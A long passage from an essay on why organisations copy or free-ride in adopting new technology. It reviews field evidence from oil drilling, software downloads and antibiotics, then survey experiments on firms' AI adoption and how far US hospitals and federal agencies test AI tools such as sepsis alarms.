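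Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, examined leased blocks off Louisiana and Texas in areas nobody had explored. Companies became less likely to start drilling as the lease went on, until the deadline approached, when drilling picked up sharply. Hendricks and Porter found this consistent with a waiting game in which each company hopes another will pay for the first well.

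But a company with no neighbours might also wait until the deadline, perhaps hoping for a higher oil price, a cheaper rig or better seismic data. C.-Y. Cynthia Lin (2009), in *Estimating Strategic Interactions in Petroleum Exploration*, therefore tested directly whether companies in the Gulf responded to their neighbours' exploration. She used the neighbour's lease dates to separate the effect of the neighbour's drilling from that of geology the two blocks share. Her results suggest that companies did not respond strategically to one another in exploration.

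Evidence from British waters is stronger. In *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, Charles Hodgson modeled companies that can drill to learn where the oil is or wait for other companies' results, and fitted the model to the wells that companies actually drilled. He estimated that without the incentive to free ride, companies would have explored about a year earlier and the industry's surplus would have been 31% higher. If all results had flowed freely between companies, the surplus would have been 38% higher.

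Hodgson's work also shows that keeping well data confidential for longer makes companies drill sooner, because they learn less by waiting. Releasing the data earlier makes each well more useful to everyone but slows drilling. Hospitals face the same tradeoff between speed and shared information. Hodgson's estimates depend on how well the model describes what companies believed about the geology, which nobody can observe directly.

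Companies can also give too little weight to free evidence. In *Experiential and Social Learning in Firms*, Thomas Covert studied companies that fracked for oil in North Dakota's Bakken Shale. Public records showed how much sand and water each company put into its wells and how much oil came out. Yet most companies gave more weight to their own wells than to those of others. Like the players in the laboratory, they trusted their own evidence too much, even with millions of dollars at stake. Unlike the rice farmers, they did little deliberate experimentation to produce more of it.

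### Following the download count

The best-known case of copying in software comes from CNET's Download.com, a free download site that showed visitors each program's popularity and reviews from earlier users. *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet* (Duan, Gu and Whinston, 2009) found that when a program moved up or down the popularity ranking, its downloads jumped or dropped by more than a gradual change in its reputation would explain. Reviews had no effect on downloads of the most popular program in a category, but they mattered more the lower a program ranked.

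This is close to copying without checking. The reviews didn't influence visitors who chose the leading program, even though the reviews were free and on the same site. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for ordinary word of mouth and for programs that become more useful as more people use them.

But a higher rank also makes a program more visible, so some people may have downloaded it just because they saw it first. Cai, Chen and Fang (2009), in *Observational Learning*, separated these explanations in a Beijing restaurant chain. At some tables they displayed the five most popular dishes and said that they were the most popular. At others they displayed dishes without mentioning popularity. Demand for the popular dishes rose by 13% to 20% when diners knew that they were popular, and display alone had no significant effect. So the diners were responding to popularity itself.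 Diners and software users risk little by copying, since they can order something else next time or delete the program, whereas a hospital would find it much harder to remove a system it had adopted.

Patients waiting for a kidney risk much more. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Juanjuan Zhang (2010) on herding among patients in the United States who turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. A patient who knows how far a kidney has travelled down the list knows how many patients or their doctors refused it, but not why. An earlier patient may have refused because the kidney was a poor match for her.

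### An antibiotic that spread by advertising

For decades, tetracycline was the textbook example of an innovation that spread from one professional to another. In *Medical Innovation*, Coleman, Katz and Menzel (1966) studied 125 doctors in four Illinois towns after the antibiotic came on the market in 1953. They dated each doctor's first use from pharmacies' prescription records and asked the doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice and friendship. Doctors with more ties to colleagues adopted the drug earlier, and the researchers concluded that its use had spread through those ties.

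Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, reanalyzed the same data and added the drug companies' advertising, which the original study had left out. Once they allowed for it, the effect of colleagues disappeared. They also argued that doctors had little reason to consult one another, because tetracycline resembled antibiotics they already used and the companies were marketing it aggressively.

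The reanalysis also has a weakness. Advertising in medical journals reaches all doctors at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed for all of them in those months. The reanalysis doesn't prove that no doctor ever followed another, but it does show that a wave of adoptions among people who know each other can look like contagion when they have only heard from the same salesmen. A developer that pitches its AI system to every hospital in a region in the same spring would produce the same pattern.

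*Informational Cascades in IT Adoption* describes how American telecommunications companies raced in the late 1990s to build national fibre-optic networks and ended up with far more capacity than anyone needed. The article calls this herding, but it gives no data to show whether the companies copied one another or shared the same mistaken forecast of demand.

*Management Fads, Pedagogies, and other Soft Technologies* (Bendor, Huberman and Wu, 2018) discusses quality circles, small groups of workers who meet regularly to solve production problems. According to figures it cites from an earlier writer, perhaps 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had adopted quality circles by 1985, and more than 80% of those adopters had dropped them by 1987. Hardly anyone produced solid evidence of whether the circles worked.

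Bendor and colleagues model such cases without assuming that people reason like statisticians. Each newcomer chooses between two options, and the chance that he picks the better one is

α × p + (1 − α) × (share of earlier adopters who picked it)

Here p is the chance that a newcomer would pick the better option on the evidence alone, and α is the weight he gives to the evidence. If newcomers give it no weight and each option starts with one supporter, every final split is equally likely. If they give it some weight, the share choosing the better option eventually approaches p, though sometimes very slowly. With p at 0.7 and a weight of 0.9 on the evidence, an average of about 70% of a thousand newcomers choose the better option. With a weight of 0.1, the average is about 59%, and any single run may end up far from it.

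The model is one possible explanation of how a fad can spread where evidence is weak, but the quality-circle figures don't confirm it. Consultants marketed quality circles heavily, as drug companies did tetracycline, so marketing may account for some of the adoption. A company that drops a practice after two years may also have evaluated it by using it, which is slower and more expensive than testing it first but still a form of checking.

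### What separates free riding from copying

The field evidence for free riding is strongest where people can see others' results and apply them to their own situation, as with the Indian seeds and British oil. Evidence for copying is strongest where choices are much easier to see than results, as with software downloads and kidneys. The table lists these conditions and includes the antibiotic case as a warning.

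| Case | Could people see others' results? | Did the results carry over? | Who was involved | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds in India | Yes, in the next field | More for wheat than for rice | Villages | Learned from neighbours and experimented too little |
| Sunflower in Mozambique | Yes, among friends | Mostly | Small circles of friends | Followed a few growers, waited when they knew many |
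| Offshore oil | Often, after a delay | Yes, for blocks side by side | A few companies | Waited in British waters, less clearly in the Gulf |
| Software downloads | Partly, in reviews | Depends on the user | Very many strangers | Followed the ranking |
| Kidney offers | No, only refusals | Depends on the patient | A queue of strangers | Followed earlier refusals |
| Tetracycline | Yes, in patients | Yes | Doctors in four towns | Probably responded to marketing |

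Whether people can see the results of others' choices matters most. A company that can read its neighbour's well data has a good reason to wait and no reason to copy blindly, since it can see whether the neighbour found oil. When people can see only what others chose, they still learn something by waiting, but they learn how popular the choice is.

Users who are similar can learn more from each other's results, so they are more tempted to wait for them, as the wheat growers did. Differences between users should push people to run their own tests, as happened with rice, but only if they notice the differences. A patient who refuses a kidney because a stranger refused it is assuming that the stranger's reasons also apply to him.

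The effect of group size is harder to judge from these cases alone, because they differ in so many other ways. An oil company with one or two neighbours knows whose well it is waiting for, and could in principle agree with them to share the cost. People who download a program have no such arrangement with the site's other visitors, and don't think of holding back so that others will test it first. But the Mozambican farmers began to hold back only when they knew many growers, which better fits the theory that free riding gets worse in larger groups.

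Hospitals choosing a sepsis alarm can usually find out which other hospitals have installed it, but they seldom see how it performed there. Their situation is therefore more like that of the people who followed the download count than that of the oil companies.

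## Do organisations copy one another when they adopt AI?

Firms that use AI tend to be close to other firms that use it. Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, trained a language model to recognise AI adoption from the text of more than 1.1 million websites, and mapped the hyperlinks among more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Firms were more likely to use AI if their industry or region produced a lot of AI knowledge, if they had direct links to sources of such knowledge, or if they were well connected in the network through which it spreads. Adopters were highly clustered and formed a rather closed group, which Dahlke and colleagues expect to slow the spread of AI to other firms.

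These effects are called epidemic because adoption seems to pass from firm to firm by contact. The same pattern would appear if firms copied one another without checking, but also if they never looked at their neighbours' choices.

### Why clusters don't prove copying

A firm may adopt AI because its rivals have and it fears losing customers to them, even if it thinks the technology is mediocre. It may want a tool that works with the ones its partners use. It may also have the same supplier as its neighbours. Hospitals that use the same records software, for example, can all switch on the same sepsis alarm. A price cut may also reach every firm in an industry in the same month.

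Aldasoro, Pal and colleagues rely on such common causes in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. To measure AI's effects on firms in the European Union, they assigned each firm the adoption rate of similar American firms as a measure of its exposure to AI. The method requires adoption by similar firms to move together in the EU and the United States, which can happen without any European firm watching an American one.

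Firms also learn useful things from one another. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) treats job moves as a network that carries AI skills and tacit knowledge between companies. A company that hires an engineer from an early adopter may well adopt AI soon afterwards because of what the engineer knows, rather than to copy the earlier adopter. *Alumni Networks, Board Characteristics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2026) found that Chinese listed companies were more likely to have adopted AI in 2018 if their chairs had alumni ties. Those ties may work across industries, where the companies are not rivals, so competition is an unlikely explanation. But the finding doesn't establish that the companies copied one another, since former classmates can share test results as well as enthusiasm.

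In an information cascade, firms adopt AI regardless of what their own tests show, and a small piece of public news can reverse the trend. Together, these two predictions distinguish a cascade from the other causes in the table.

| Why adopters cluster | If a firm's own trial goes badly | If one modest bad report comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | It adopts anyway | Adoption can collapse |
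| Competition | It adopts anyway if falling behind would cost enough | Little changes while rivals keep the tool |
| Compatibility | It adopts anyway if matching others is worth enough | Little changes while partners keep the tool |
| Shared supplier or price cut | It usually refuses | Firms that were already doubtful refuse |
| Learning from others' results | It adopts only if those results outweigh its own | Little changes, because there is already much evidence |

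An organisation's decision to ignore its own test is weak evidence of a cascade. For example, a hospital that has read twenty trials from elsewhere with good results is right to discount one bad result of its own.

It can be hard to tell whether firms adopt because of competition or because of a cascade. Suppose each trial is right 70% of the time, and the first two firms adopted before anyone felt competitive pressure. As in the basic cascade model, the third firm adopts even if its own trial goes badly. If a public report as reliable as a trial is also negative, the chance that the tool is good falls to 36%, and the firm doesn't adopt.

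Now suppose that going without the tool while rivals use it costs the firm half as much as adopting a bad tool would. The firm will adopt if the chance that the tool is good is above 25%, so it adopts despite both the report and its own trial. A second bad report would stop it from adopting. If falling behind costs more than adopting a bad tool, the firm adopts even when it is certain that the tool is bad, so no test result will change its decision.

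### Telling firms what their rivals do

Researchers can avoid most of these confusions by changing only what firms believe about their rivals. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) did this through a Bank of Italy survey. About 3,080 firms guessed what share of firms of their own size and sector used AI or robots. A random half then saw the actual share, calculated from the previous year's answers. Finally, all the firms estimated how many competitors would use these technologies by 2027 and reported their own plans.

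Most firms thought their rivals were further behind than they were. In the group that got no information, 93% guessed too low, and the average guess was 24.6 percentage points below the actual figure. The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected to use AI or robots by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. It changed their own plans as follows.

| Technology | Firms planning to use it by 2027, without the information | Effect of the information |
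|---|---|---|
| Robots | 37.6% | +6.7 points |
| AI that makes predictions | 48.1% | +2.1 points, not statistically significant |
| AI that generates text or images | 52.2% | −0.2 points, not statistically significant |

A firm became 0.704 percentage points more likely to plan on using robots for each extra percentage point of competitors it expected to adopt. The results for AI are less clear than they look, because the experiment could not rule out increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI, which are about the size of the effect on robots.

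Cullen and colleagues suggest that more firms were already planning to use AI, which left less room for an increase, and that firms may be wary of following others that are mostly still experimenting. Another possible reason is that the figure they gave firms combined AI with robots, so manufacturers may have thought mainly of robots and could not tell from it how many of their rivals used AI.

An overlapping team then ran a similar experiment on AI alone, reported in *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026). It covered 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries, through a survey run by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. Half of the firms learned what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. This time the information clearly raised planned investment in AI. Firms that received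 it planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next twelve months to AI, compared with 8.33% for firms that did not.

For each extra percentage point of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI, it planned to put another 0.57 percentage points of its own investment into AI. Beliefs about foreign firms made no significant difference. Firms that learned they had overestimated their domestic rivals' investment lowered their own plans, so the effect did not come only from reading about AI in the questionnaire.

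In a strict cascade, the number of followers shouldn't matter, but these firms responded to it, as players in the laboratory often do. They may have given each adoption some weight as evidence, rightly or wrongly, or felt more pressure as more rivals invested. The information mainly changed how much firms planned to spend. Its effect on whether they would invest in AI at all, the yes-or-no choice in the cascade models, was positive but not statistically significant.

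Both experiments give a further reason to doubt that copying explains most adoption. About half of the Italian firms without the information planned to use generative AI by 2027, but on average they expected only 19.3% of their competitors to be using AI or robots by then. In the twelve-country survey, 78% of the firms without the information planned to spend something on AI, while firms believed on average that about 16% of similar firms in their own country had invested in it. Most of these firms can't have been following a crowd of close competitors, because they didn't think there was one. They may still have been following famous companies in other industries, or the news.

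### Fear of falling behind, or evidence that AI works?

Cullen and colleagues describe two reasons why rivals' adoption could affect a firm's own decision. Under the competition channel, the firm adopts to avoid falling behind. Under the learning channel, it takes its rivals' decisions as a sign that the technology is profitable, and only this channel can produce an information cascade.

To separate learning from competition, the researchers compared more and less concentrated markets. Competition should matter less where a few firms dominate, because each has fewer rivals to fall behind. In Italy, the response on robots was somewhat larger in concentrated markets, and Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part. In the twelve-country study, the response was larger in less concentrated markets (0.80 points, against 0.42 in more concentrated ones) and among smaller firms,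 as the competition channel would suggest. Neither comparison is reliable. The Italian differences were not statistically significant, and in some of the European subgroups the information shifted beliefs too weakly to support precise estimates. Concentration may also be a poor measure of rivalry, since two airlines that share a market can watch each other closely.

The lack of any response to foreign firms is more informative, and it somewhat favours competition over learning. Baumann and colleagues point out that it fits both explanations, because a firm may learn less from companies that work under different institutions. That makes sense for software tied to national tax or employment law, but whether a general-purpose chatbot saves office workers time should not depend much on which country they are in. If firms were mainly learning whether AI works, I would expect foreign investment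 to have some effect.

*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) examines what firms believed about AI itself and what they did a year later. According to his registration of the experiment, *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), Menkhoff planned to divide about 6,000 German firms into three equal groups in June 2024. One group would read about studies that found substantial productivity gains from generative AI, another would learn how widely its own industry used AI, and the third would get no information.

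The information made firms more optimistic about what AI could do for productivity, though no more certain. A year later, it had also made firms more likely to adopt AI, but only where the survey respondent had a lot of say in decisions. That limit is plausible, because a change of mind in someone with no authority could hardly have affected a purchase. This is the only one of these experiments that measured adoption rather than plans.

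News that competitors had adopted AI also led firms already using it to cut their prices, presumably because they expected tougher competition. Firms not yet using AI became more optimistic about their own business. They may have taken their rivals' adoption as a sign that AI could help them too, since fear of falling behind alone would have made them more pessimistic.

### Parents who pay for something they distrust

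The clearest evidence of pressure without learning comes from families. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom how much they would give up for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. Randomly chosen parents received either the subscription or a cash bonus of random size, whichever they had valued more, so parents had no reason to misstate their figure.

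Each parent gave four dollar amounts, one each for if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. The average amount rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage point increase in use, and was more than 60% higher when 80% of the other teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

Half of the parents also read that high school students who had used AI for a semester did nearly 20% worse on a later test without it. On average, these parents came to believe that AI would harm their children's skills, yet they offered just as much for the subscription. However, 57% of them said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the parents who had not read about the harm.

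Public news like this should matter a good deal in a cascade, because followers have little evidence of their own. Parents wanted the tool more when other families had it, and two further experiments tested whether they took other families' use as a sign of quality. In one, 200 parents considered a case in which either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI. In the other, 674 parents learned that the share was 40% or 80%, figures taken from earlier survey responses. The higher share did not significantly change parents' support for a ban in either experiment, or their opinion of the product's quality in the second.

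The published version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, calls this a "rat-race dynamic". Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that firms and countries face similar pressure. The comparison fits best where success depends on doing better than others, as it does with school marks. A consultancy can lose a contract because a rival drafts proposals faster, but a better sepsis alarm at one hospital does not harm patients at another.

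The method may also overstate how much parents care about their neighbours. Seeing four figures side by side can prompt people to vary their answers, and half of the parents recruited dropped out because they failed a question about how the payment worked. The warning may have had little effect on demand because it concerned long-term skills, while parents were paying for help with this term's homework. In a version of the experiment that did not mention the short-term benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more.

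Inside organisations, people may also follow others to avoid blame. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) reports that choosing AI made people regret their decision more, but less so when AI use was the norm. It also cites a 2018 finding that seeing others use AI increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. A manager who buys the same system as everyone else has an excuse if it fails, whether or not the manager thinks the others know something about its quality.

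### What copying does for the firms that copy

Firms have a further reason to imitate if investors reward them for it. Masi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AI skill herding and capital investment*, studied firms whose AI hiring resembled that of their peers. Imitation alone did not reliably attract capital, and its effect depended on the firm's other resources. They estimate that, for a firm near centres of AI research that raises $1 million of equity a year, copying brings in about $630,000 more if the firm has strong technical staff and about $510,000 less if it doesn't.

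Masi and colleagues found this effect when they measured imitation by job advertisements, but they found no gain in capital when they measured it by the skills of the people a firm actually employed. Investors seem to respond to what they can see of a firm's AI plans, as hospitals do when they count a developer's customers. Masi and colleagues use "herding" for any similarity in hiring, whatever its cause. They also measured money raised, so their results do not show whether the firms that copied became more productive.

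Firms may give a false impression of how much they have adopted AI. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission has warned companies against "AI washing", or overstating their investment in AI. *Caught up in the AI rat race* points out that competition might push firms to exaggerate their investment, but might also lead heavy investors to hide it from rivals. A firm that follows others could therefore be responding to exaggerated claims, or be unaware of the most serious adopters.

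Adoption has run ahead of the benefits managers notice. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. This pattern would appear if firms had copied one another into a useless purchase, but also if they had bought something cheap and were still learning to use it, and executives who used AI themselves averaged only about an hour and a half a week. Executives may also miss modest gains, as Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI raised labour productivity by 4% at the European firms that adopted it.

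### How strong is the case for cascades?

It is fairly well established that firms respond to their rivals' adoption of AI, at least in their plans. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Peer Effect in Corporate Data Factor Investment Decisions*, reached a similar conclusion about Chinese companies' investment in data, and named learning and competition as motives. But none of these studies compared a firm's own test results with its decision, so none observed a firm setting aside its own evidence to follow others. They also haven't shown a wave of AI adoption collapsing after minor bad news.

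The evidence for competitive pressure is stronger than the evidence for learning from others' choices. Competitive pressure explains the price cuts in Germany, the indifference to foreign firms, and why parents paid more for a tool they thought no better. Learning from others probably also plays a part, and the best evidence for it is the German firms' greater optimism about AI. Cascades may matter more than these studies suggest where deployers hardly compete, as with hospitals choosing a sepsis alarm, because the firms and parents studied had rivals to worry about.

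The difference matters for evaluation because competition lowers the value of a test. In the earlier example of fifty hospitals, a perfect test was worth 120 to one hospital, because it had a 40% chance of preventing a loss of 300. If a hospital that refused the tool lost 100 to its rivals, the test would save it only 200 in that case and be worth 80. If refusing cost 300, the test would be worth nothing. Published results can break a cascade, but they would not change the decision of a deployer that loses as much by refusing a bad tool as by adopting it.

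Cullen et al. and Baumann et al. recommend that governments tell firms how many of their competitors use AI, as a cheap way to speed up adoption, and their results suggest that this would work. But the number of adopters doesn't show how well the systems performed, so the campaign would put more pressure on firms to adopt without giving them a better reason to. Cullen et al. also recommend that governments publicise the productivity benefits of new technologies, which is more useful to a firm that is still deciding, provided somebody has measured them.

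## How much do deployers evaluate AI systems themselves?

Most US hospitals that use predictive models report testing them on their own data. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) combined 2,562 general hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 and 2024 surveys. About 75% had machine learning or other predictive models in their electronic records. Of those hospitals, 62.6% evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models in 2023, and 70.7% did so in 2024. The share that assessed bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

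Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed the 2024 answers separately in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* and found slightly lower rates, probably because they selected the hospitals somewhat differently.

| Check on the hospital's predictive models | 2023 | 2024 | 2024, second analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
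| Monitoring after deployment | – | 58.1% | 53.3% |

Part of the rise may come from a change in which hospitals answered. The 2,562 hospitals gave 4,055 answers over the two years, so about 1,500 answered in both years and more than 1,000 in only one.

Hospitals tend to do all of these checks or none. Everson and colleagues found that 46.7% of model users did all three for most or all of their models, and 32.6% did none. If the checks were independent, the rates in the table's last column would give about 18% and 8%. The checks probably go together because they share their most laborious step. Once a hospital has matched a model's scores with each patient's outcome, it can look for bias by splitting the same records by sex or race. The main obstacle may therefore be setting up a team and its data, more than deciding whether each model deserves a test. That points to a lack of capacity rather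 than free riding, since a free-riding hospital would skip the tools that others had already tested and test the rest.

Large organisations are more likely to have the capacity to evaluate AI systems, and to have models to test. Huang and colleagues found predictive models in 87.9% of hospitals that belonged to a health system and 40.1% of independent ones. The figures were 94.4% for hospitals with at least 400 beds and 65.0% for those with fewer than 100. After adjusting for other differences, hospitals in a system were 26.8 percentage points more likely to use models, a larger difference than those associated with size or choice of electronic records vendor. Independent hospitals that used models also evaluated them less often in 2023, according to earlier work cited by Everson and colleagues.

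In 2024, 78.2% of hospitals that used predictive models had at least one from the company that supplied their electronic records. Huang and colleagues also report that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a large increase in one year may partly reflect how people answered the question. But a hospital that doesn't know who built its model is unlikely to have weighed the developer's test results, so some hospitals may not even be relying on trust in the developer.

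Hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that in the 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, 81% used some AI and 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Hospitals that used AI used it for an average of 9.4 of the 16 tasks the survey listed. The paper does not report how many hospitals had tested these tools, and the 2024 evaluation questions covered only predictive models. The rates in the table therefore leave out the tools that hospitals have been adding fastest.

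In 2024, 40.2% of hospitals that did all three checks on their predictive models already used generative AI, compared with 61.1% of those that did only one. Another 40.2% of the hospitals that did all three planned to start within a year. They may have been preparing their own tests, or waiting to see how the tools worked elsewhere. Hospitals that did no checks had the lowest rate of use, at 28.2%, so adoption did not consistently fall as checking increased.

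### What a hospital's answer can show

One person, usually the head of information technology, fills in the survey for each hospital, and nobody checks the answers. "Evaluated for accuracy" could mean a silent trial lasting several months or a few hours of analysis in a spreadsheet.

The question also lets a hospital count tests that its health system ran. A system that tested a model once, on pooled data, could truthfully report a test at all its hospitals. For Epic's new sepsis model, 95 tests, one per organisation, would have been enough for all 731 hospitals to answer yes. Pooled testing is an efficient way to obtain general results, but it can hide local ones. An average over the nine hospitals that tested the old model would not have shown that it barely beat chance at one of them.

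The answers can also make hospitals look less careful than they are. Both teams counted a hospital as evaluating its models only if it evaluated most or all of them. A hospital that tests the three models that affect treatment, but not the six that help with billing and scheduling, would answer "some" and be grouped with hospitals that test nothing. Everson and colleagues' 32.6% must include some hospitals that made this sensible choice, though the figures don't show how many.

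A smaller survey gives reason to doubt the answers on bias. Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 43 non-profit health systems in the autumn of 2024. Most were large and many had teaching hospitals, so one would expect them to do more bias testing than the average hospital. Yet while 74% said they always measured how much staff used their AI tools, only 17% always measured effects on disparities between groups of patients. The two surveys asked different questions, and a model can be equally accurate for all groups and still widen a gap in care. Even so, the 17% is hard to reconcile with bias checks on most models at over half of hospitals, unless many of those checks were light.

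### The sepsis model that spread first

The old version of Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals before a large outside test appeared. Until then, hospitals had the developer's own figures, which were well above the AUROC in the University of Michigan's 2021 test on 38,455 hospital stays.

The AUROC understates how badly the alarm did on the wards. For every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. At an alarm setting within the range that Epic recommended, the model flagged about 180 patients, of whom about 22 had sepsis. It missed the other 44 or so patients with sepsis, and staff who responded to every alert would have checked about 158 patients who did not have it.

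Trust in the developer better explains why hospitals had adopted the model without such a test than free riding or lack of skill does. There was hardly any published evidence to free ride on, and lack of skill can't fully explain it because the users included university hospitals with statisticians on staff. Price may have mattered too. Poon and colleagues note that health systems have been able to get such risk models at fairly modest cost for more than five years. When a feature comes cheaply with software a hospital already owns, the committee that would ask for evidence may never review it, although the hospital will later spend more on the nurses' time it takes up than on the feature itself.

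Some of the first hospitals to use the model may well have tested it properly without publishing the results.

Hospitals also adopted the new version before anyone had published a test of it across several health systems. The 2026 test found it better than the old one, so this second wave of adopters chose well. But they relied on much the same kind of evidence as the first wave, which had chosen badly.

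Sepsis alarms in general remained common after the bad news of 2021. By late 2024, 67% of the health systems that Poon and colleagues surveyed had deployed one, from Epic or another developer, in at least some areas, and 48% had deployed it fully. Only 38% of those working on models that predict patients' risks, including sepsis alarms, reported a high degree of success. Keeping such an alarm may still be reasonable if the alternative is no alarm, but a hospital needs local results to know that.

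### What a test costs and who cannot afford one

There is no standard price for evaluating a clinical AI system. Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paying for clinical AI* that a vendor's bill to a hospital leaves out much of the real cost, including engineering, validation and oversight. They describe an academic health system that offered AI note-taking to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user, but needed a team of ten to install and support it. Another organisation, which ran AI on its own machines, paid salaries of more than $100,000 a year and over $200,000 for servers.

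Those salaries allow a rough estimate of what testing costs. If an analyst earning $100,000 a year spends three months on a silent trial, the trial costs $25,000, not counting the doctors who must decide which patients really had the condition. At that rate, a hospital with nine AI tools would spend $225,000 to test each of them once, and would have to repeat some tests whenever a developer released a new version. A chain of twenty hospitals could share the analyst's salary, which would reduce the cost to about $11,000 per hospital.

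Small hospitals also need longer to collect the evidence. Suppose an alarm truly catches 60% of sepsis cases, and a hospital wants to measure that share to within ten percentage points either way, with the usual 95% confidence. The number of cases it needs is

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92

If one admission in twenty involves sepsis, a hospital with 30,000 admissions a year sees 92 cases in about three weeks. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year needs 22 months to see as many, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. For rarer conditions, a small hospital may never gather enough cases to learn anything useful.

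So a small hospital can reasonably skip its own test, though it still needs evidence from somewhere. Among the mostly large systems in Poon and colleagues' survey, 47% named money as one of the two biggest barriers to using AI, and only 14% named a lack of in-house expertise or technology. Small hospitals, which the survey hardly covered, might answer quite differently.

Nievelstein, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence*, write for an international federation of specialists in children's imaging. In their experience, smaller centres often lack the staff and money to examine vendors' claims, especially in poorer countries, and few radiology departments give anyone protected time to lead on AI. Yet these centres can have the greatest need for a local test. The paper cites a model trained on adults' chest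 X-rays that made errors in nearly half of infants when checking for an enlarged heart, because infants' chests have different proportions. A clinic that treats mostly children could not safely rely on even a good test done on adults.

### Certifying the hospital and not the tool

In 2026 the Joint Commission, a non-profit body that accredits American hospitals, began offering a certificate for the responsible use of AI. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, the scheme is voluntary and open to any health care organisation. Assessors look at governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, tool monitoring, transparency and training. They do not validate or certify individual products.

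A certified hospital could therefore be using a sepsis alarm that performs poorly, as long as it had a sound process for detecting the problem. Whether that process would catch the problem depends on what monitoring the hospital actually does. The certificate is based on *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that buyers ask vendors how they tested a tool, how they looked for bias, and whether they would validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. It also recommends that, after deployment, hospitals check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than tools that handle paperwork.

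That advice fits the reasonable-judgement view of evaluation, since it tells hospitals to focus their effort where a mistake would do the most harm. The guidance also allows a hospital to get its monitoring from the vendor, such as through a dashboard in the records software. This helps hospitals without analysts, but it makes them rely on the developer again, which went wrong with the sepsis model. Vendors often have no plan to monitor their tools either. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

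Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest network in New Jersey, was the first health network to earn the certificate. Its announcement lists the areas that the assessors reviewed but gives no performance figures for any tool, so another hospital could learn from it that the network has an AI committee, but not which sepsis alarm to buy. A large network that already had a governance structure was also likely to test its tools anyway. The certificate may do more good if it persuades middling hospitals to set up the team and data that the survey results suggest many of them lack.

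In December 2026, the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation program that will assess how imaging facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

### Federal agencies that tested and did not tell

Federal agencies more than doubled their reported use of AI between 2023 and 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The buyers were the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. GAO read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. It chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the results don't generalise to all federal purchases.

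None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, and none of their policies required it. Under government-wide guidance from April 2025, agencies should share such lessons through an online repository run by the General Services Administration, but these four had little to contribute.

Deployers can evaluate a system without sharing what they learn. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried a system called SoKat, which searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials concluded that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost, and they retired it in January 2023 before it went into full use. They wrote down no lessons, although the department was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention.

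The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, used AI to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Its staff found that the model struggled to tell different kinds of dwellings apart, and expected it to do worse on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not have known about it. The agency then renewed the contract for another year. By February 2026 it had retired the system.

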